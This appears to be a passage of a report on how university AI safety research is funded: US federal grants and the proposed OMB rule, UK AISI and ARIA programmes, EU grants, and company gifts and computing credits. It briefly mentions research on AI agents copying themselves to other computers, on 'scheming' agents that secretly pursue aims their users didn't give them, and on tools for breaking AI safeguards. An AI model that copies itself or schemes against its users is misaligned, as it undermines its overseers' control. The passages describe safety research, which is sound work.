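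With SLES closed, AI safety groups have to fit their work into broader federal programmes. NSF's regular computer science programmes support work on robustness, interpretability and verification. Its National AI Research Institutes bring several universities together around a theme, which suits a professor who wants to join a large team better than one who needs to fund a group. Defence agencies such as DARPA, one of Stuart Russell's funders before his Berkeley centre opened, also pay for research on reliable AI. These programmes usually serve a military need and set milestones, so their terms can be more like a contract's.

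The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, mainly does its own AI model testing and standards work, so professors are more likely to collaborate with it than to run a group on its grants. The National AI Research Resource, a shared-computing program led by NSF, offers computer time. Even if it met all of the example group's computing needs, the group would still need to raise $520,000 a year.

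No reliable total exists for federal spending on university AI safety research, but NSF grants of every kind have become harder to get. By mid-April 2026, the agency had made 613 awards in the fiscal year that began in October, according to data from the monitoring group Grant Witness cited in APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026). That was about 20% of the usual number for that point in the year. The money awarded was about a third of the usual amount, so the average award must have been about two-thirds larger than usual.

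The government was shut down for six weeks, from 1 October to mid-November 2025 (Lieberman 2026, *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December*), which is too short to account for an 80% fall over more than six months. NSF may have made up part of the shortfall by the end of the fiscal year in September.

### Grant terminations

Before 2025, a university could generally expect to keep a federal award unless it broke the terms or agreed to end the award early. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, the government added a clause to its grant guidance that lets agencies end an award if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". No agency used the clause until Trump returned to office, according to the National Law Review (2026).

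Universities have since won some cases and lost others. In August 2025 a judge restored grants at UCLA, and about a week later the Supreme Court allowed cuts at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to proceed, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) newsletter *FYI This Week*. That November another order temporarily barred the administration from fining the University of California system or cutting its federal funding. The judge said the White House was running a pressure campaign that violated the First Amendment and several laws. AIP (2025) reported that the administration had sought nearly $1.2 billion from UCLA in a deal to restore its terminated grants.

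The California case matters to AI safety groups, even though it wasn't about AI, because it shows that a professor can do good work, report on time and still lose a grant over a dispute between the government and the university. Having several federal grants doesn't protect against that, because the administration can cut them all at once. Adding a foundation grant would help more.

In *New Jersey v. OMB*, a court is considering whether agencies can apply new priorities to old awards. At a hearing in May 2026, the judge pointed out that applicants must explain how their projects fit an agency's priorities, and questioned whether those priorities could change retroactively.

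### The proposed grants rule

On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, proposed a rule on ending discretionary awards, which are those where the agency chooses the recipient, as with most research grants. The rule would let an agency end such an award whenever doing so was in the agency's interest, judged by its priorities at the time. The agency would have to give a brief reason but wouldn't have to offer an appeal. A university could sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but can't order the agency to restart the grant.

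Agencies could also suspend an award, generally for up to 90 days. If federal grants paid for the whole example group, a 90-day suspension could leave the university to cover nearly $150,000 in direct costs. *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, warns that the broad power to terminate grants could discourage investment in long-term projects. An agency's priorities, and the officials who set them, can easily change before a student finishes a PhD.

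The rule would also change how agencies choose projects. Senior political appointees would review every discretionary award before an agency issued it, and they could override the peer reviewers. According to the law firm Dorsey, the appointees would have to favour a broad range of recipients and put rigorous, reproducible work ahead of an institution's prestige. That could help a good group at a less famous university.

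The proposal, as quoted in McDermott's *OMB proposes major overhaul of Uniform Guidance*, would also require appointees to prefer institutions with lower overhead rates, "all else being equal". Even if this preference only broke ties, it could matter often, because close decisions are common when an agency has many good proposals and little money. It could also favour the more expensive project if appointees did not count total cost as part of "all else". Suppose one university charges 60% overhead on $300,000 of direct costs and another charges 40% on $400,000. The second university has the lower rate, but its project costs $560,000, compared with $480,000 for the first.

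The proposal doesn't cap overhead, according to *OMB Proposes Sweeping Changes to Federal Grants* (2026), a summary from AACOM, an association of medical colleges. It ends the administration's earlier effort to impose 15% caps, according to Times Higher Education's *White House aims to establish political oversight of federal grants* (2026).

Under the proposed rule, grants generally couldn't pay for publication unless a law required it or the agency approved it case by case, according to SIOP's *Office of Management and Budget Releases Proposed Rule on Federal Financial Assistance*. The rule would also restrict spending on conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their work, so the example group might have to use gifts to send its students to present their results.

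### The case for and against the rule

The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) aims to oversee spending more closely, give the government's grant rules clear legal force, and reduce work for recipients. OMB argues that between 2021 and 2024 agencies used grants to promote diversity policies that had little to do with the purposes Congress approved. It cites a 2024 Senate committee report on NSF, which put the share of new grants directed to diversity initiatives and other "far-left perspectives" at 27% in 2024, up from 0.29% in 2021.

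Those percentages depend on how the committee classified each grant. NSF's review criteria encouraged applicants to discuss diversity. The SLES solicitation, for example, listed the full participation of women and under-represented groups among the benefits a project could offer. A count based on such language could include technical projects that spent little on diversity work. A complaint about how agencies choose projects also doesn't explain why they need broad power to cancel existing grants.

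Some critics of the rule accept part of the complaint behind it. The Federation of American Scientists' *This Proposed Rule Could Change American Science Forever* (2026) acknowledges that the federal funding system is burdensome, favours large and well-connected institutions, and relies on slow, risk-averse peer review. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, agreed with OMB's stated principles of transparency and accountability. But in a letter quoted in The Daily Signal's *House Weighs Senate Funding Bill*, she argued that the rule would undermine research and conflict with Congress's control of federal funding.

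Universities object most to political control over which projects get and keep money. Harvard urged OMB to drop the proposal, arguing that it would politicise funding, slow scientific and medical advances, and damage national security and competitiveness (Sweet, 2026, *University opposes changes to federal-grant guidelines*). Most of the nearly 500,000 public comments opposed it. Senate Democrats argued that OMB lacked the legal authority to issue the rule. OMB conceded that it couldn't quantify the costs, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from AIBS, a biologists' association.

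Political review could be a particular problem for AI safety researchers, because their findings may embarrass companies or support regulation that an administration opposes. Peer reviewers outside government have less reason to care about either. An administration worried about AI could also use political review to direct more money to safety research. Either way, a group's funding would depend more on who was in office.

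### Where the rule stands

OMB wanted the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026. Congress barred OMB from finalising the rule, or anything substantially similar, until 11 December. It did so in a temporary funding law, which the House passed 370 to 48 and Trump signed on 2 September. According to *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (Zhang, 2026), OMB staff could apparently keep working on the rule in the meantime.

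The White House soon considered an executive order that would have let political appointees block NIH grants. It backed away in late September after Collins objected, according to Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming*. Other agencies tried to adopt parts of OMB's proposed rule. In November more than 100 organisations, including the Association of American Universities, complained to Congress that NSF and the Education Department had proposed rules that mirrored OMB's, according to Knott's *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). By then NSF had received thousands of comments on its draft. By 18 November it had removed the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal, according to AIBS.

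At the start of December, Congress had not agreed on funding beyond 11 December, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The White House has asked for changes to spending levels in a temporary extension that would run to 31 March 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). An extension would keep the rule on hold only if Congress also extended the clause that blocks it. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House spending committee, insists that any final agreement block the rule, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Such an agreement would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

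Blocking the rule wouldn't make existing grants safe. Jacob Leibenluft, who worked at OMB under Joe Biden, told NOTUS that the rule largely puts into writing what the administration already does. Agencies can still try to use the older termination clause, and universities can challenge terminations in court. For a group with a federal grant, the practical question is how long it could pay its staff during a court case.

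## Public money in the UK, Canada and the EU

The UK government now funds AI safety research more directly than the US government does, and some of its grants are open to professors in any country. But most of these grants are short-term, and the managers of the two largest programmes have each cancelled a funding round they had announced.

### Who chooses the projects

Three public bodies matter most in the UK. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests AI models, advises the government, and funds outside research that could help with both. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, works through research councils. One of these, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), covers most computer science. Academics usually propose the topics for council grants, and other academics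 review the proposals.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is smaller and takes more risks. It appoints programme directors and gives each a budget and wide freedom to choose projects. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that an ARIA programme should seek a capability that changes people's idea of what is possible, could bring very large social and economic returns, and is unlikely to come about without ARIA. A proposal that a research council would fund is therefore a weak candidate for ARIA money.

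### The funders of the Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on alignment and on control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. The UK government's official listing, *The Alignment Project*, gives two priority questions. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt them. A monitor that stops a coding agent from copying itself to another computer would help with this. The second is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions in the first place. Here, a training method that leaves the agent with no tendency to copy itself would help.

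The fund began with just over £15 million from a coalition of public and private funders. More funders had joined by February 2026, when the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported a total of £27 million.

| Type of funder | At the launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public and research bodies | AISI, UKRI, ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
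| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Foundations, nonprofits and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund | The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures |

Even the original £15 million was a lot for such a specialised subject. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. That figure covers only part of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, which grew so quickly in 2025 that the British fund soon looked small beside them.

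OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, Renaissance Philanthropy administers the money, and OpenAI says its contribution doesn't influence how AISI selects projects. AISI's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, but OpenAI's statement could still be true because funders don't have to use that right. Still, a professor whose work might embarrass OpenAI has good reason to ask whose money would fund the grant.

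### From application to payment

Researchers had six weeks from the launch to submit an expression of interest. Under the timetable in its *How to apply*, the AI Security Institute would shortlist applicants within a week of the deadline, give those shortlisted four weeks to write a full proposal, and decide between 5 and 19 November 2025. Decisions would come at most ten weeks after the expression-of-interest deadline, whereas NSF aims for six months. The government announced the awards in February 2026, three months after the last planned date, though the winners may have heard sooner.

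The AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" (whether anyone could use the results) and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass on all five. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the expression of interest needed only a rough budget, and professors could submit it before their university approved it.

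Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a research sponsor, an AISI expert who advised on methods, risks and budget. Sponsors couldn't sit on the panel that judged the finished proposals, because AISI didn't want them to argue for projects they had helped shape.

AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The success rate was therefore at most 7.5%. About one application in eight reached the shortlist, and 59% of those won a grant. The process was fairly considerate to applicants, since most of those rejected had written only a short form, although they got no individual feedback on it. Only shortlisted applicants spent a month on a full proposal.

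Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI was willing to consider larger ones. Some came with computing credits. The grants covered all eligible costs, including some overhead.

The length of the grants is a bigger problem for a university group than their size. AISI advised applicants to plan for four to six months if it funded the project directly, and for six to 24 months across the wider coalition. A grant could pay a PhD student for work on the project, but AISI didn't intend it to cover a four-year PhD. The student couldn't lead the project unless the university employed them. AISI expected work to start about two weeks after the university signed the agreement, which is too soon to recruit a postdoc. After applicants complained, AISI said they could build hiring time into the project plan and that it wouldn't reject a strong proposal just because the team still had to recruit.

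These terms suit professors who already have a student or postdoc with time to spare, and theorists, who can often start work without hiring anyone.

AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. Suppose a university has a £450,000 grant for a one-year project and spends £37,500 a month. If AISI reimburses January's costs in March, after a February report, the university will have spent £75,000 of its own money by the end of February. A large university can easily cover that, but a small nonprofit might not be able to.

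The grant ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. If the team can't finish the project, the funders can stop paying and may ask for some of the money back. The university owns any intellectual property, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it. Limits on publication depend on the funder and the project, so it's worth settling them before a PhD student starts work they will need to publish. AISI doesn't usually negotiate its funding agreement, and the other funders may use different agreements.

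### How much the first round awarded

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government described the £27 million as the funding available. But a later version of AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that over £27 million was awarded to more than 60 projects in the first round.

The average grant depends on which total the 60 projects shared. If it was £27 million, the average was £450,000, or about $600,000 at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution. That would cover the example group's direct costs for a year. If it was the original £15 million, the average was £250,000, which would cover less than seven months.

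The £27 million was probably the size of the fund in February 2026. The government announced £12 million of it alongside the awards, when it was still planning a second round that would have needed money. AISI may have committed the rest to extra projects later, which would explain the newer wording. None of these announcements lists the amount of each grant, so the average grant size is uncertain.

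The government had said the second round would open in summer 2026, but the round didn't go ahead as planned. By August, AISI was saying on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI had told the unsuccessful applicants, who numbered at least 740, that they could revise their proposals and try again in a later round.

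### Who received the grants

AISI's announcement doesn't break down the 60 grants by type of recipient. It describes three projects, two of them led by university professors. Universities have announced three more, so at least five of the grants went to academics. Universities tend to publicise their grants, so this small sample is a poor guide to their share of the total.

The fund reached well beyond established safety groups. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, for example, are economists who study how rules, incentives and information shape behaviour. They plan to model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what happens when designers choose what the system remembers and forgets. Existing economic theory covers only part of this problem, because a company can make an AI agent forget a secret but can't do the same with an employee.

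Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The Stanford method makes the outcome follow a known probability distribution. Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether the method works at a meaningful scale, and whether its predictability can help them steer a model towards better-aligned solutions. The second test matters more for safety, because a predictable training process could still produce a dangerous model.

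Two other Stanford projects are more mathematical, according to the university. Ben Van Roy will build a general model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi leads a project on the data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports a grant to Smolin, who works at the school, and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University for work on trust and misalignment between people and AI systems.

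Four of the five are mainly theoretical, so their research is cheaper than the example group's, since an economist doesn't need a $140,000 engineer. Funding researchers like these for a year or two is also a low-cost way to find out whether their methods help with alignment. The risk is that they treat alignment as a new application for a favourite model and return to their old subjects when the funding ends, particularly if there is no second round.

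The third project in AISI's announcement belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is developing "Scientist AI", which has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. Bengio is also one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest throughout its assessments, and the advisers' stated job is to guide the fund's direction rather than to choose which projects to fund. When a fund relies on leading experts for advice, some of them or their colleagues will often be strong applicants too.

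### AISI's smaller grants

The first grant scheme run by the AI Security Institute (AISI) funded research on "systemic" safety, meaning the protection of the infrastructure and institutions that use AI. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 300 applicants competed for 20 seed grants of up to £200,000, each for about 12 months of work. EPSRC and Innovate UK, another part of UKRI, ran the review. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the field to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice. The success rate was below 7% overall, similar to the Alignment Project's, and 24% among shortlisted applicants.

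Seventeen of the 20 projects include at least one university, and Oxford and Edinburgh each took part in three. The three projects without a university are led by the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI and data science), the government's Health and Safety Executive and the company Newtons Tree.

Judging by their titles, only about five of the 20 projects look like technical AI safety research. They include an Oxford project to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate computers, and a study at King's College London of how groups of AI agents cooperate. Another five or so, on subjects such as hazardous industries and the oversight of AI in hospitals, count as safety research if "serious harm" includes ordinary accidents. The rest cover topics such as smart glasses and privacy, AI in the courts, and workers' skills. Many of these are worthwhile, but they would be of little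 use to a funder worried about losing control of advanced AI.

A £200,000 grant would be too small to support the example group. It would pay the group's postdoc and one PhD student for a year, leaving about £73,000 for overhead and other costs.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025, offering £50,000–200,000 to universities and nonprofits in any country. AISI's *Grants* describes a similar two-stage process, with a decision about eight to ten weeks after the first form. Applicants had to propose research that wouldn't happen without the grant. This condition is sensible for a funder but awkward for professors, whose strongest proposals tend to grow out of work they are already doing.

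### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, began with the idea that an AI system should come with a mathematical guarantee of safe behaviour. For this guarantee, researchers first write a "world model", a mathematical description of the setting in which the system will act, including what they don't know about it. They also write a specification of what counts as safe. The AI system must then provide a proof certificate, an argument that a computer can quickly check, showing that the system meets the specification within the world model.

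For an electricity grid, the world model might describe the power lines, the generators and the range of likely demand. The specification might say that the chance of a blackout in a given hour must stay below one in a million. An operator who didn't understand the AI controller could still check its certificate before switching the controller on. But the proof covers only the model of the grid. If the engineers left out a common kind of fault, a blackout could still happen even though the certificate was valid. Writing a good enough world model is much harder for an AI system that deals with people, and may not be possible.

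The theory part of the programme has gone largely to universities. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 12 theory projects led by researchers at universities including Oxford, Edinburgh, York, Bristol, Birmingham, Pisa and Tallinn. Independent researchers and small organisations lead others. By September 2026, ARIA had marked four of those 12 university projects as closed. A separate group of nine UK teams, two of them led by Oxford researchers, set out to apply such guarantees in areas including infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing (University of Oxford, 2025).

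ARIA also planned to pay a single team to build the machine learning systems that would use these tools. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists the budget as £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's total. According to ARIA (2025), the work would have run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, and applications closed on 1 October 2025. Less than two months later, ARIA announced a change of direction. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists that part of the programme as cancelled.

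In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then programme director, attributed the decision to the speed of progress in frontier AI. ARIA no longer saw much point in paying for specialised AI systems to use its tools, and chose instead to make the tools broader and more powerful so that the next generation of AI could build on them. The decision was reasonable, because by late 2025 the leading AI companies were improving their models so quickly that an £18 million team would have struggled to keep up.

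It was also hard on the bidders, who had prepared proposals for a two-year project and then lost the chance to win it. University groups probably suffered less than others. ARIA had wanted one founding team to set up what was in effect a new organisation, and it decided instead to expand the programme's work on tools, where universities already hold many of the projects. ARIA's freedom lets a programme director drop a failing plan in weeks, where a research council might take years, but it also means that applicants can't assume a published plan will survive.

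Nora Ammann has since taken over as programme director. ARIA says the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and it has opened a rolling call for cybersecurity projects. The programme now aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, which is partly a different goal. Software that resists attack could limit the damage done by a hostile AI system, so it still fits a broad definition of AI safety. But a project that uses AI to check a chip design may do nothing to make AI itself safer.

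### UKRI's wider role

UKRI spends much more on AI in general than on AI safety, and it supports university safety researchers mainly through broader programmes. Its centres for doctoral training pay for groups of PhD students who start together and take courses alongside their research. King's College London and Imperial College London have run one on safe and trusted AI. A centre can fully fund a professor's student for a whole PhD, which an AISI grant can't, but the professor usually has to compete with colleagues for each place.

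UKRI fellowships fund promising researchers for several years while they build independent careers, and fellows can choose to work on AI safety. Responsible AI UK, a UKRI-funded network led from the University of Southampton, covers broader topics, including fairness, accountability and AI's effects on society. A project on biased hiring software would fit the network well but wouldn't normally count as AI safety research.

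A newer kind of award gives large sums to whole laboratories. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, presents the funding as a grassroots approach for a country that can't match the big technology companies' spending on computing. The two labs do fundamental AI research, which could make AI systems more reliable or only more capable. Their £60 million is more than twice the Alignment Project's fund, so counting all of it as safety funding would seriously overstate the total.

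The Alignment Project, the systemic safety grants and Safeguarded AI add up to at most about £90 million, or roughly $120 million, over several years. The public money for AI safety in these programmes is less than that, because the total includes private contributions to the Alignment Project, the less relevant systemic grants and ARIA's work on cybersecurity. Coefficient Giving spent more than £90 million on technical AI safety grants in 2025 alone. The UK total leaves out the Challenge Fund and any safety work that UKRI pays for through ordinary grants, fellowships and PhD places. This UKRI work could be substantial, but finding it would mean reading through UKRI's computer science grants one by one.

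### Canada and the EU

Canada's AI Safety Institute supports academic research through CIFAR, a research organisation that helps run the country's national AI strategy. CIFAR asks for proposals on AI safety, so applicants have less choice of topic than with an ordinary research grant. Both organisations belong to the Alignment Project's coalition, and Canadian researchers have benefited from British programmes. McGill University and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, are partners in one of Oxford's systemic safety grants, and LawZero is based in Montreal.

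The EU's most attractive grants for a professor come from the European Research Council (ERC), which has no programme specifically for AI safety. Researchers choose their own topics, and panels of scientists judge the proposals. The University of Southampton's *From AI authoritarianism to melting glaciers* (2026) reports that four early-career researchers won nearly €7.5 million in ERC Starting Grants, an average of about €1.9 million each. Their subjects include political trust, the ocean beneath Antarctic sea ice and the evolution of plankton. British universities can compete for ERC grants because the UK takes part in the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe.

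| Programme | Typical award | Usual length | Choice of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | 4 to 24 months | Alignment and control |
| AISI systemic safety grants | Up to £200,000 | 12 months | Risks to infrastructure and society |
| ERC Starting Grant | About €1.9 million at Southampton in 2026 | Up to 5 years | The researcher's own |
| Horizon Europe joint project | Often several million euros, shared between the partners | 3 or 4 years | The European Commission sets the theme |

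The average Southampton grant is worth about €375,000 a year over five years. That is less per year than the largest Alignment Project grants, but it lasts long enough to fund a PhD student from start to finish. ERC researchers can normally take their grant with them if they move to another university in a participating country, while a move ends an Alignment Project grant. A young professor with a strong idea in AI safety should therefore usually try for an ERC grant first and treat AISI's money as a supplement. However, ERC reviewers may know little about alignment, so applicants have to persuade them that the proposal is excellent computer science, mathematics or economics, whether or not the reviewers worry about advanced AI.

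Most other Horizon Europe money for AI goes to joint projects. The European Commission publishes a theme, such as trustworthy AI in industry, and organisations from at least three countries apply together. A university group may be one of a dozen partners, receiving enough money for a postdoc or two and taking on a share of the meetings and reports. This can work well for a group that already collaborates with European companies. A professor who mainly needs to fund a small team with its own research agenda would take on a lot of administration for a modest part of the budget.

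## Company gifts, computing time and research awards

Company awards are usually smaller than government and foundation grants, and many require much less paperwork. Companies often give computing time or access to AI models instead of some or all of the cash. A research group's obligations to the company depend mainly on the legal form of the support.

| Form | Publication | Intellectual property | Reporting | Overhead |
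|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | The group decides | Stays with the university | Little or none | None, or a small charge on gifts |
| Sponsored research contract | The sponsor often sees papers first and can ask for a delay | Open to negotiation; the sponsor often gets a licence | Milestones and deliverables | The university's usual rate |
| Credits for computing or model access | The group decides, within the supplier's terms of use | Usually stays with the university | Little | Usually none |
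| Pooled fund run by a third party | The fund's agreement decides | The fund's agreement decides | Regular reports | The fund sets a limit |

These terms are common, but an individual agreement can differ on any of them. The terms of use for AI models may forbid some of the attacks that a safety researcher wants to test, so a professor should get written permission before a student builds a thesis on such attacks.

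### Gifts from Google and Amazon

Google's 2025 awards for professors included a call for proposals on safety, with alignment among the suggested topics. Under Google Research's *AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security*, a university could receive up to $100,000 for about a year's work, as an unrestricted gift that Google didn't intend for overhead. Google Research's *Google Academic Research Award Program recipients* lists Vitaly Shmatikov at Cornell, who is working on protecting AI agents from manipulation, and Pratik Soni at Utah, who is developing a way to prove where AI-generated media came from. Google also pairs each winner with one of its own researchers.

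Google asks applicants how they plan to share their results, but its guide for 2026 applicants states that the answer doesn't bind anyone who receives a gift. Some awards have different terms, usually because the project must use a particular product or method. Winners of those awards must release their software, models and other intellectual property unless they agree otherwise with Google. Most academics would be happy to do so, but a group that builds an automated tool for breaking AI safeguards might not want to release it.

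Amazon Research Awards combine cash with credits for Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business. In May 2026 Amazon announced about 70 recipients at 49 universities in 11 countries, according to Amazon Science's *Fall 2025 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* and the University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* (2026). Lu Wang at Michigan won an award for measuring and monitoring "scheming", in which AI agents secretly pursue aims their users didn't give them. Yael Kalai at MIT won one for using cryptography to make AI safer.

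Awards in that round were worth up to $100,000 in cash and $70,000 in credits, depending on the topic, according to UC Santa Cruz. Awards were smaller in the next round, in spring 2026. University at Albany's *Amazon Science* lists awards of $50,000–80,000, and Granted AI's copy of the call on AI agents lists average awards of no more than $70,000 in cash and $50,000 in credits. In the example group, $70,000 would pay for a PhD student for ten and a half months or the postdoc for just over nine.

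Amazon takes no rights to the results and encourages researchers to publish them. It assigns each project a contact at the company and hopes for regular communication, which is much less demanding than the monthly milestone reports AISI requires.

Even a gift can involve the university's administrators. The University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards* (2026) tells professors to fit the university's gift charge within Amazon's limit and not to sign the gift letter themselves. A 5% charge, for example, would take $3,500 from a $70,000 award. Albany sends the same awards through its sponsored programmes office, which asks for the finished application five working days before the deadline.

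### OpenAI's grants since 2023

In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt launched a $10 million grant programme for research on "superalignment", the problem of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals, with separate fellowships for graduate students. Topics included interpretability and "weak-to-strong generalisation", or how a strong model behaves after learning from a weaker supervisor. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline.

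The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) put the programme's acceptance rate below 2%. The rate for the Alignment Project was up to 7.5%. Oxford's grant, led by Philip Torr, pays for the research of one doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, whose ideas formed the core of the proposal. He is using interpretability methods to study how language models reason. Oxford didn't announce the size of the grant.

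One of OpenAI's later programmes is NextGenAI, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research* describes as a consortium with 15 founding academic partners, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. It offers research grants, computing funds and access to OpenAI's models to support research that uses AI, so a biologist could benefit as easily as a safety researcher. OpenAI also contributed to the Alignment Project in February 2026 and announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers in April.

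The fellowship lasts less than five months, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment team. A professor who took on a student with a Fast Grant in 2024 therefore had little reason to expect OpenAI to renew the grant. Such a grant is most useful when it covers all of a student's remaining time or the university has promised to cover the rest.

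### Research contracts

A company might contract with a group to measure how often its coding agent reveals passwords. The contract would set the tests, the dates, the price and the ownership of any new software. The company would probably also want to read the paper before publication, so it could remove confidential information or apply for a patent.

A publication delay of a month or two is usually tolerable, but a right to block publication isn't, especially if the work is part of a student's thesis. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports better terms for a research network that OpenAI agreed to support in November 2026: the research teams control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. A safety group could ask for both terms in a contract.

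Contracts also cost companies more than gifts. At a 50% overhead rate, a $200,000 contract leaves about $133,000 for direct costs, assuming none of it pays for tuition. A $200,000 gift with a 5% charge leaves $190,000, and a company would need a $285,000 contract to match that. A company that doesn't need control over the work can therefore support more research with a gift. Companies and universities seldom publish their contracts, so it is hard to say how much AI safety research is funded through them.

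### What computing credits are worth

The chipmaker Nvidia made the largest recent pledge of computing for university safety research. On 14 October 2026 it promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Nvidia says UK cloud companies will provide $50 million of access a year for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most will go to the wider UK research community, and some will go to Imperial College London, the Oxford-led BOLD laboratory and the SOFAIR laboratory led by University College London.

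Many details are still missing. A week later, Carrillo (2026) reported in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that Imperial hadn't said which of its projects or departments would benefit.

The pledge is nominally about twice the total for the three British programmes in the previous section. At $50 million a year, it could meet the computing needs of 625 groups like the example. Britain almost certainly doesn't have that many AI safety groups, so either some will use far more computing than the example group, or much of the pledge will support work less closely connected to safety. Large experiments could be a good use of the pledge, since few professors can afford to train or repeatedly test a big model. But they also need engineers, whose salaries can't be paid with Nvidia's computing time.

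The face value of a credit is the supplier's price, which can be well above its value to a group. Suppose a company gives the example group $80,000 in credits, and another supplier would sell the same computing for 30% less, or $56,000. If a quarter of the credits expire before the group can use them, the group gets computing worth $42,000. Moving its code to the new system might take the engineer two weeks, at a cost of about $5,400. The credits would then be worth about $36,600, less than half their face value.

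Cloud credits are worth much more to a group that already uses the supplier and spends them all. For that group, $80,000 in credits would save the full $80,000. If the university charged 50% overhead on cloud computing, the credits could save $120,000 of a sponsored grant, though some universities exempt cloud computing from overhead.

Credits can also free money for staff, but only if the group already has a computing budget and its funder lets it move the money. The example group could then spend its $80,000 computing budget on a fourth PhD student for a year. For a group with no computing budget, credits only make new experiments possible. Credits can't cover the $520,000 that the example group spends on people, so if the grant that paid the engineer and postdoc ended, the group might still have credits but nobody with time to use them.

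Large donors face the same choice between giving computing time and giving cash. The charitable foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori has bought computing time from the cloud company CoreWeave for universities and nonprofit research institutes. By May 2026 it had donated $108.3 million of this computing time for AI and other scientific research, according to Observer. The same amount in cash would cover the direct costs of 180 groups like the example for a year. The donated computing time would meet the computing needs of about 1,350 such groups, but it couldn't be used to pay researchers.

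The foundation bought the computing from another company, so the $108.3 million is probably a better guide to market value than Nvidia's own valuation of its British pledge. But the purchase also supports CoreWeave, whose cloud runs on Nvidia technology and in which Nvidia invested $2 billion in January. With cash, researchers could have chosen a cheaper supplier, bought their own machines or hired an engineer. A gift of computing is most useful to a group that already has enough staff and knows which experiments to run.

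### Pooled company funds

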